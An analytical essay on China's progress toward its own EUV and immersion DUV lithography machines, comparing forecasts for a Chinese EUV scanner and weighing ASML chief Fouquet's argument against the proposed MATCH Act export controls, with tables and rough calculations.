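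Langdao describes its 15-watt model as a low-power source and is developing a stronger one. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that a South Korean company making EUV sources for inspection equipment could truthfully announce a similar feat, but that it would mean little for commercial chipmaking (*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, 2026). Langdao has shown that a young Chinese company can assemble a complete source largely from domestic parts, which weakens the claim about suppliers more than the claim about power.

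### What the forecasts count as success

Published forecasts for a Chinese EUV machine range from 2028 to 2044, mostly because the forecasters mean different things by a machine. They include the AI Futures Project, the bank UBS, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Frank Rohmund, who heads Zeiss's semiconductor division. Rohmund spoke to Bloomberg TV in September 2026, as reported by 권 (2026) in *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"*. Two Korean academics, Ahn in Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade* and Kwon Seok-joon of Sungkyunkwan University in TrendForce, disagree with each other.

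| Forecaster | What counts as success | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 (official target 2028) |
| Dylan Patel | Pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| Kwon Seok-joon | A "Chinese ASML" | Possibly by 2036 |
| Ahn Jin-ho | A machine fit for high-volume manufacturing | Unlikely by 2036 |
| UBS | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV machine | Not within a decade |
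| Frank Rohmund | China's own EUV machine | About 2041 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial production at 5 nm or better | 2037 to 2044 |

Patel and the AI Futures Project could both be right. ASML's machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so a Chinese machine might reach that stage in 2030 and still need another decade. The Shenzhen project could also meet its target and still need another decade. ASML took ten years to get from its full prototype of 2010 to 5 nm production, and the same pace from 2028 or 2030 would lead to 2038 or 2040. Kwon's "Chinese ASML" might not need EUV, since the phrase could also describe a company that sells DUV machines.

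UBS based its view on patents for light sources and lasers, which suggested that China was about where ASML stood fifteen years before mass production. Patents are a poor guide to a secret project, and these don't cover the mirrors, where China seems weakest. Rohmund called fifteen years a "reasonable" estimate but added that China's pace was hard to gauge. He knows the optics very well, but he sells them to ASML and argued against further export controls in the same interview.

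The AI Futures Project is the only one of these forecasters to set out its arithmetic in full. One method takes the whole history of the industry. The 23 years from the 1997 consortium to 5 nm production, added to 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, give 2038. Added to 2021, when Huawei and others began serious work, they give 2044. The other method matches machines. It treats the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 as equal to an ASML demonstration machine from 2006 or 2008, which was 14 or 12 years away from 5 nm production:

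2025 + 12 = 2037

2025 + 14 = 2039

The midpoints of the two ranges are 2041 and 2038. The project treats them as starting points, and moves them earlier for factors such as hired engineers and state money, and later for weak suppliers and inexperienced fabs. It also expects AI to speed up some of the work, such as simulation and writing the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine needs, but doesn't quantify the effect.

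ASML is the only precedent, so the result depends heavily on which of its machines one uses for comparison. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, according to Reuters. If the Shenzhen machine is closer to that prototype, the same method gives 2044. The comparison is plausible, given the state of the Shenzhen machine's optics.

The method also assumes that China moves at ASML's pace. If China moved 50% faster, matching the machines would give 2033 or 2034. To reach large-scale 5 nm production by 2030, it would have to do in five years what took ASML twelve to fourteen, working 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast. By August 2026 the Shenzhen machine had run for well over a year without exposing a wafer, so China has shown no sign yet of working that fast.

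## Whether export controls speed up China's own toolmaking

Fouquet's third claim is that China would work faster if export controls went further. In May 2026, in Reuters' *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market*, he compared the country to someone in a desert who learns that no more food is coming: "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" Spelled out, his argument has four steps:

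1. Chinese fabs prefer ASML's machines while they can buy them, so Chinese scanners find few customers.
2. A cutoff forces the fabs to use Chinese scanners, however poor.
3. Use in fabs makes those scanners better.
4. In time they become good enough to sell abroad, and Western governments have no say over who gets them.

In September 2024 Fouquet objected mainly to the motives behind the American export controls. He said that the campaign had become more "economically motivated" and that the national security case for it was "getting harder and harder" to make, in a Reuters report that TechCentral carried. Two years later he focused on consequences, telling the Financial Times that some restrictions were legitimate, but that excessive ones leave people without hope, which drives them to develop their own technology and may turn them into strong competitors. (Sputnik's *阿斯麦公司总裁* (2026) relays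 these remarks in Chinese.) In the Semafor interview of November 2026 he reportedly defended the sale of older machines to China as a way to preserve the gap.

Fouquet therefore favours maintaining a generation gap by withholding the newest machines and selling older ones. The Dutch licensing rules already do something close to this, so in practice he is defending the present arrangement against a stricter one.

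### The Chinese machines so far

| Maker | Machine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE | SSA600, a dry scanner for the 90 nm node | In production by May 2025 |
| SMEE | SSA/800, an immersion scanner for the 28 nm node | Announced in 2023, not in use at any fab by August 2026 |
| Yuliangsheng | Immersion scanner for the 28 nm node | On trial at SMIC since September 2025 |
| Aishengna | Immersion scanner for the 28 nm node | Low-volume production since July 2026 |

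Yuliangsheng's machine is codenamed Mount Everest. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times compared it with ASML's NXT:1950i, a design from about 2008, and reported that SMIC hoped to bring Yuliangsheng's machine into a production line from 2027. Yuliangsheng may have delivered three machines to fabs for testing by the end of 2025, though nobody has confirmed this.

Aishengna is a state-owned company founded in Shanghai in August 2023 with capital of seven billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has no website. It took over teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and shares an address with Yuliangsheng, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). In July, the company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The first were due to go to the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong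 and the memory-chip maker CXMT before the end of 2026.

Many of the critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries of parts held the 2026 plan to five machines, according to Tom's Hardware. This weakens the last step of Fouquet's argument for now. Export controls can still affect a Chinese scanner that depends on Japanese parts, and a customer abroad would have to wonder whether the supply would last.

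SMEE is more optimistic. In November 2026 it showed a new generation of scanners and claimed that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A high domestic share is much easier to reach in a simple machine than in an immersion scanner. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a scanner with an overlay of 15 nm, more than six times the 2.40 nm at which Dutch licensing begins. State media also once reported the successful development of the SSA/800 but soon deleted the report. It is best to reserve judgment on SMEE's claims until a chipmaker confirms them.

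### What five machines can show

If China progresses from the Yuliangsheng trial in 2025 at the pace ASML once did, it would make 7 nm chips in volume on its own scanners between 2033 and 2036. Aishengna's machine can reportedly reach 7 nm already with multipatterning, but that does not by itself contradict the estimate, which is for commercial production. The first five machines are going to fabs for validation, and by August 2026 neither their overlay nor their throughput was public. Without the overlay figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the machine is practical for 7 nm production or whether its optics merely allow it.

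Throughput matters as much. ASML's best immersion scanner exposes 330 wafers an hour. Suppose it spends 70% of the month exposing wafers, while a young Chinese machine manages 100 wafers an hour for half the month (all of these except the 330 are invented figures). In a month of 720 hours they would expose

330 × 720 × 0.7 ≈ 166,000 wafers

100 × 720 × 0.5 = 36,000 wafers

and five of the Chinese machines would do little more than the work of one of ASML's. JPMorgan's analysts made the same point in words after the news in July. What counts in high-volume manufacturing, they wrote, is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs".

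Even the 20 machines planned for 2027 would be far fewer than the roughly 130 immersion scanners that Tom's Hardware says ASML delivers in a typical year. The estimate of 2033 to 2036 would look wrong if, for example, SMIC ran 7 nm wafers on Aishengna's scanners for several months at a yield close to what it gets from ASML's. A fab with no alternative might also accept a much worse machine, and then volume production could come earlier than ASML's history suggests. Fouquet makes this point, and the trials so far neither confirm nor refute it.

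### Do Chinese fabs buy at home only when they must?

Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The share was above 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, and it was 25% in metrology, which covers measuring and inspecting wafers. In lithography it was 18%, and most of those tools were for older chips and packaging.

This is what one would expect if Fouquet is right. Export controls cover many advanced etching and deposition machines, while ASML has continued to sell China scanners that can make 7 nm chips. Chinese fabs switched to domestic tools where the controls forced them to, but kept buying ASML's scanners. In October 2026 Fouquet said that Chinese demand for equipment remained strong and that new fabs should support it in 2027 and beyond (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).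 But lithography machines are also the hardest of these tools to build, so China would probably develop them last even if every foreign supplier sold freely.

Beijing is pushing as well. Since the end of 2025, new production capacity has had to get at least half of its equipment from Chinese makers. Tom's Hardware thinks this guarantees the new scanners their customers. As described, however, the rule applies to a fab's equipment as a whole. If scanners made up a fifth of the bill (an assumption), a fab could buy every one of them from ASML and still comply by buying

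0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

of everything else in China. That is well above today's shares, so the rule puts some pressure on fabs to try a Chinese scanner, but a ban on ASML's machines would put far more.

### A programme older than the controls

China set out to build its own lithography machines long before anyone stopped it from buying them. SMEE was founded in 2002 with that aim, and the government made EUV a national goal in 2015, four years before Washington pressed the Dutch to block an EUV sale. China kept trying to build its own machines while it could still buy them, and there is little reason to think that selling it older ones now would make it stop.

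Being able to buy ASML's scanners may have kept China from succeeding at building its own. SMEE did not get an immersion scanner into regular use in its first two decades, when Chinese fabs could buy ASML's fairly freely. Between 2020 and 2023, Huawei lost access to TSMC, the United States imposed broad controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began to require licences for the better immersion machines. Yuliangsheng appeared in 2022 and had a machine at SMIC in 2025, and a successor company was producing scanners a year later. This timing fits Fouquet's argument that export controls speed up China's toolmaking. Some of the speed must come from state money and from SMEE's engineers, who had twenty years of practice, but the controls are a plausible reason why both were put to work so urgently.

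Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, goes further. He says in Gordon (2026), *'I told you so'*, that the controls backfired by spurring China to invest in its own industry. Kumar had predicted in 2022 that they would fail. Most of the article's evidence concerns chips and AI models. For example, Nvidia's share of data-centre chips in China fell to 34% in the first half of 2026 as Huawei gained ground. This shows buyers turning to a domestic supplier when imports are restricted. But Huawei could supply them because SMIC already had ASML scanners to make Huawei's chips, and a fab that loses access to ASML has no other supplier of that quality.

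At the 2024 conference where he called the controls economically motivated, Fouquet also said they were slowing Chinese chipmaking. Controls can slow the making of chips while speeding up the making of tools, so this doesn't contradict his argument about toolmaking. But it does make that argument harder to win, since a government concerned mainly with how many advanced chips China makes over the next few years might accept faster toolmaking in exchange for slower chipmaking.

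### The MATCH Act

The stricter controls that Fouquet is resisting are in the MATCH Act, which members of both American parties introduced in April 2026. Existing rules restrict only some immersion DUV machines, but the bill would cover all of them (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). Nobody in China could buy even the NXT:1980Di. The bill would also restrict the servicing of machines that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory-chip maker YMTC already have.

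Negotiations have softened the bill. The first version also barred the whole country from buying cryogenic etching machines, which etch wafers at very low temperatures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, an amendment dropped that ban and left immersion DUV machines as the only equipment banned countrywide. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes the cuts to resistance from allies and American technology companies. On servicing, the House text of March 2026 required American officials to seek licence requirements with "a licensing policy of denial". By December, the rule was that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

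Allied governments would have 150 days to bring in equivalent controls. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that use American software, technology or components. Those rules would almost certainly cover ASML's machines, since their light sources come from a California company that ASML bought.

The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who leads the effort in the Senate, gives two reasons for the bill. The first is that Chinese firms can get around restrictions on named companies by buying through subsidiaries and front companies, which a countrywide ban would prevent. The second is that companies in allied countries sell and service equipment that American companies may not. The office also calls immersion scanners a "chokepoint", meaning equipment that China cannot make for itself. According to 葉, Ricketts argues that keeping such machines out of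 China is necessary to stop it from developing its own chip industry, while Fouquet predicts that this would have the opposite effect.

The servicing rules may matter more than the ban on sales. SMIC makes its most advanced chips, including the processors Huawei designs for phones and AI, on ASML machines it already owns. A stockpile of scanners protects a fab against a sales ban, but the scanners still need parts and skilled engineers. Chinese fabs have been preparing for servicing restrictions by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market. Washington had been pressing ASML since April 2024 to stop servicing some machines it had sold before 2024.

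The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Its backers wanted to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate banking committee, agreed to this on 3 December, and Faisal reports that nobody else's approval was needed. Congress expected to hold the final vote before its year-end break.

Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden had backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. These governments' main objection is that allies should agree on controls together. That objection would hold even if a ban slowed Chinese toolmaking,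 so it doesn't support Fouquet's warning. ASML does rely on the warning, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology.

### How much faster would China have to work?

Suppose that without a ban Chinese scanners would replace ASML's in 2036, the later end of the estimate above, and that a ban from 2027 would bring this forward to year B. Chinese fabs would then go without new immersion machines for B − 2027 years. In return, the West would lose its control over the supply 2036 − B years early. If a year of one is worth a year of the other, the ban breaks even at

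B − 2027 = 2036 − B, so B = 2031.5.

The ban would do more harm than good only if it cut the nine years that China needs by more than half. If it sped China up by less, for example to 2033, China would face six years of shortage and the countries imposing the ban would lose three years of control.

The assumption of equal value is doubtful. Two points favour Fouquet. The shortage would be partial, because the fabs could keep making chips on their existing machines for years, and a Chinese rival that sells abroad would not disappear in 2036. On the other side, control over supply is worth little to a government that never uses it, and a policy of selling older machines until China no longer wants them uses it only to keep out the newer ones. The early years also deserve more weight if what matters is how many AI chips China can make before 2030.

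The idea that a ban could halve the time is a guess. Progress since 2022 was fast by SMEE's standards, but it happened under the existing controls. Beijing has acted for years as though the West might cut it off completely, so a further ban would probably add less to the government's effort than the first controls did. It would affect the fabs more, because they would have to use Chinese scanners in production and accept the results.

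### What ASML stands to lose

China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. TrendForce puts it at 19% for the first quarter of 2026 and 14% for the second. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its total 2026 sales, which include servicing. China's share of total sales was roughly 16% in the first half, so ASML must expect Chinese buying to pick up in the second half. Chinese fabs have a reason to buy early if a ban is coming.

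In July ASML forecast revenue of €43 to €45 billion for 2026, a fifth of which is about €9 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, which would be most of ASML's Chinese business. JPMorgan estimates a smaller loss, 10% of the revenue expected for 2028. Its analyst Sandeep Deshpande expects ASML's sales elsewhere to rise considerably, but not enough to make up for China, according to Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026). Fouquet said in May that the chip market would be short of supply "for quite a while", so ASML could probably find other buyers for part of what it makes.

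Fouquet has a reason to oppose the bill, though a smaller one than two years ago, and the fear of a Chinese rival seems real. ASML's shares fell 8% on the news of Aishengna's five machines. His interest matters more for what he leaves out, which is when Washington should use China's dependence on ASML by withholding something. ASML profits from every year in which Chinese fabs depend on it, whether or not any government uses that dependence, but Washington gains nothing from it unless it is willing to withhold something.

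### Hard to copy, but sure to be copied

Fouquet says that nobody can easily copy EUV, and also that China will build its own machines if the West pushes too hard. Both claims can be true if he means that EUV will be hard to copy for the next several years, and that China would build DUV machines now and EUV machines later. A cutoff could lead China to build an EUV machine some years sooner, though that could still be a long time from now.

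EUV is nevertheless a difficult case for his argument. It is the one kind of scanner that China has never been able to buy, so if a cutoff speeds up copying, the effect should be strongest there. Yet in the same month as the desert comparison, he said that China had made little or no progress on EUV, and seven years after the block the Shenzhen prototype had still not exposed a wafer. Fouquet would still keep the block in place, so he evidently accepts that withholding a machine works if the machine is hard enough to copy.

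Immersion DUV is somewhere in between, and the case for the MATCH Act depends on how long China needs to copy it well. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Zhang that Chinese lithography equipment would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. If that means scanners fit for volume production, a ban would cause a short disruption and ASML would permanently lose its Chinese customers. If China needs until 2033 or 2036, a ban could hold its chipmakers back for most of a decade. A longer lag strengthens the case for the ban, so Fouquet's estimates help the bill's sponsors more than they help him.
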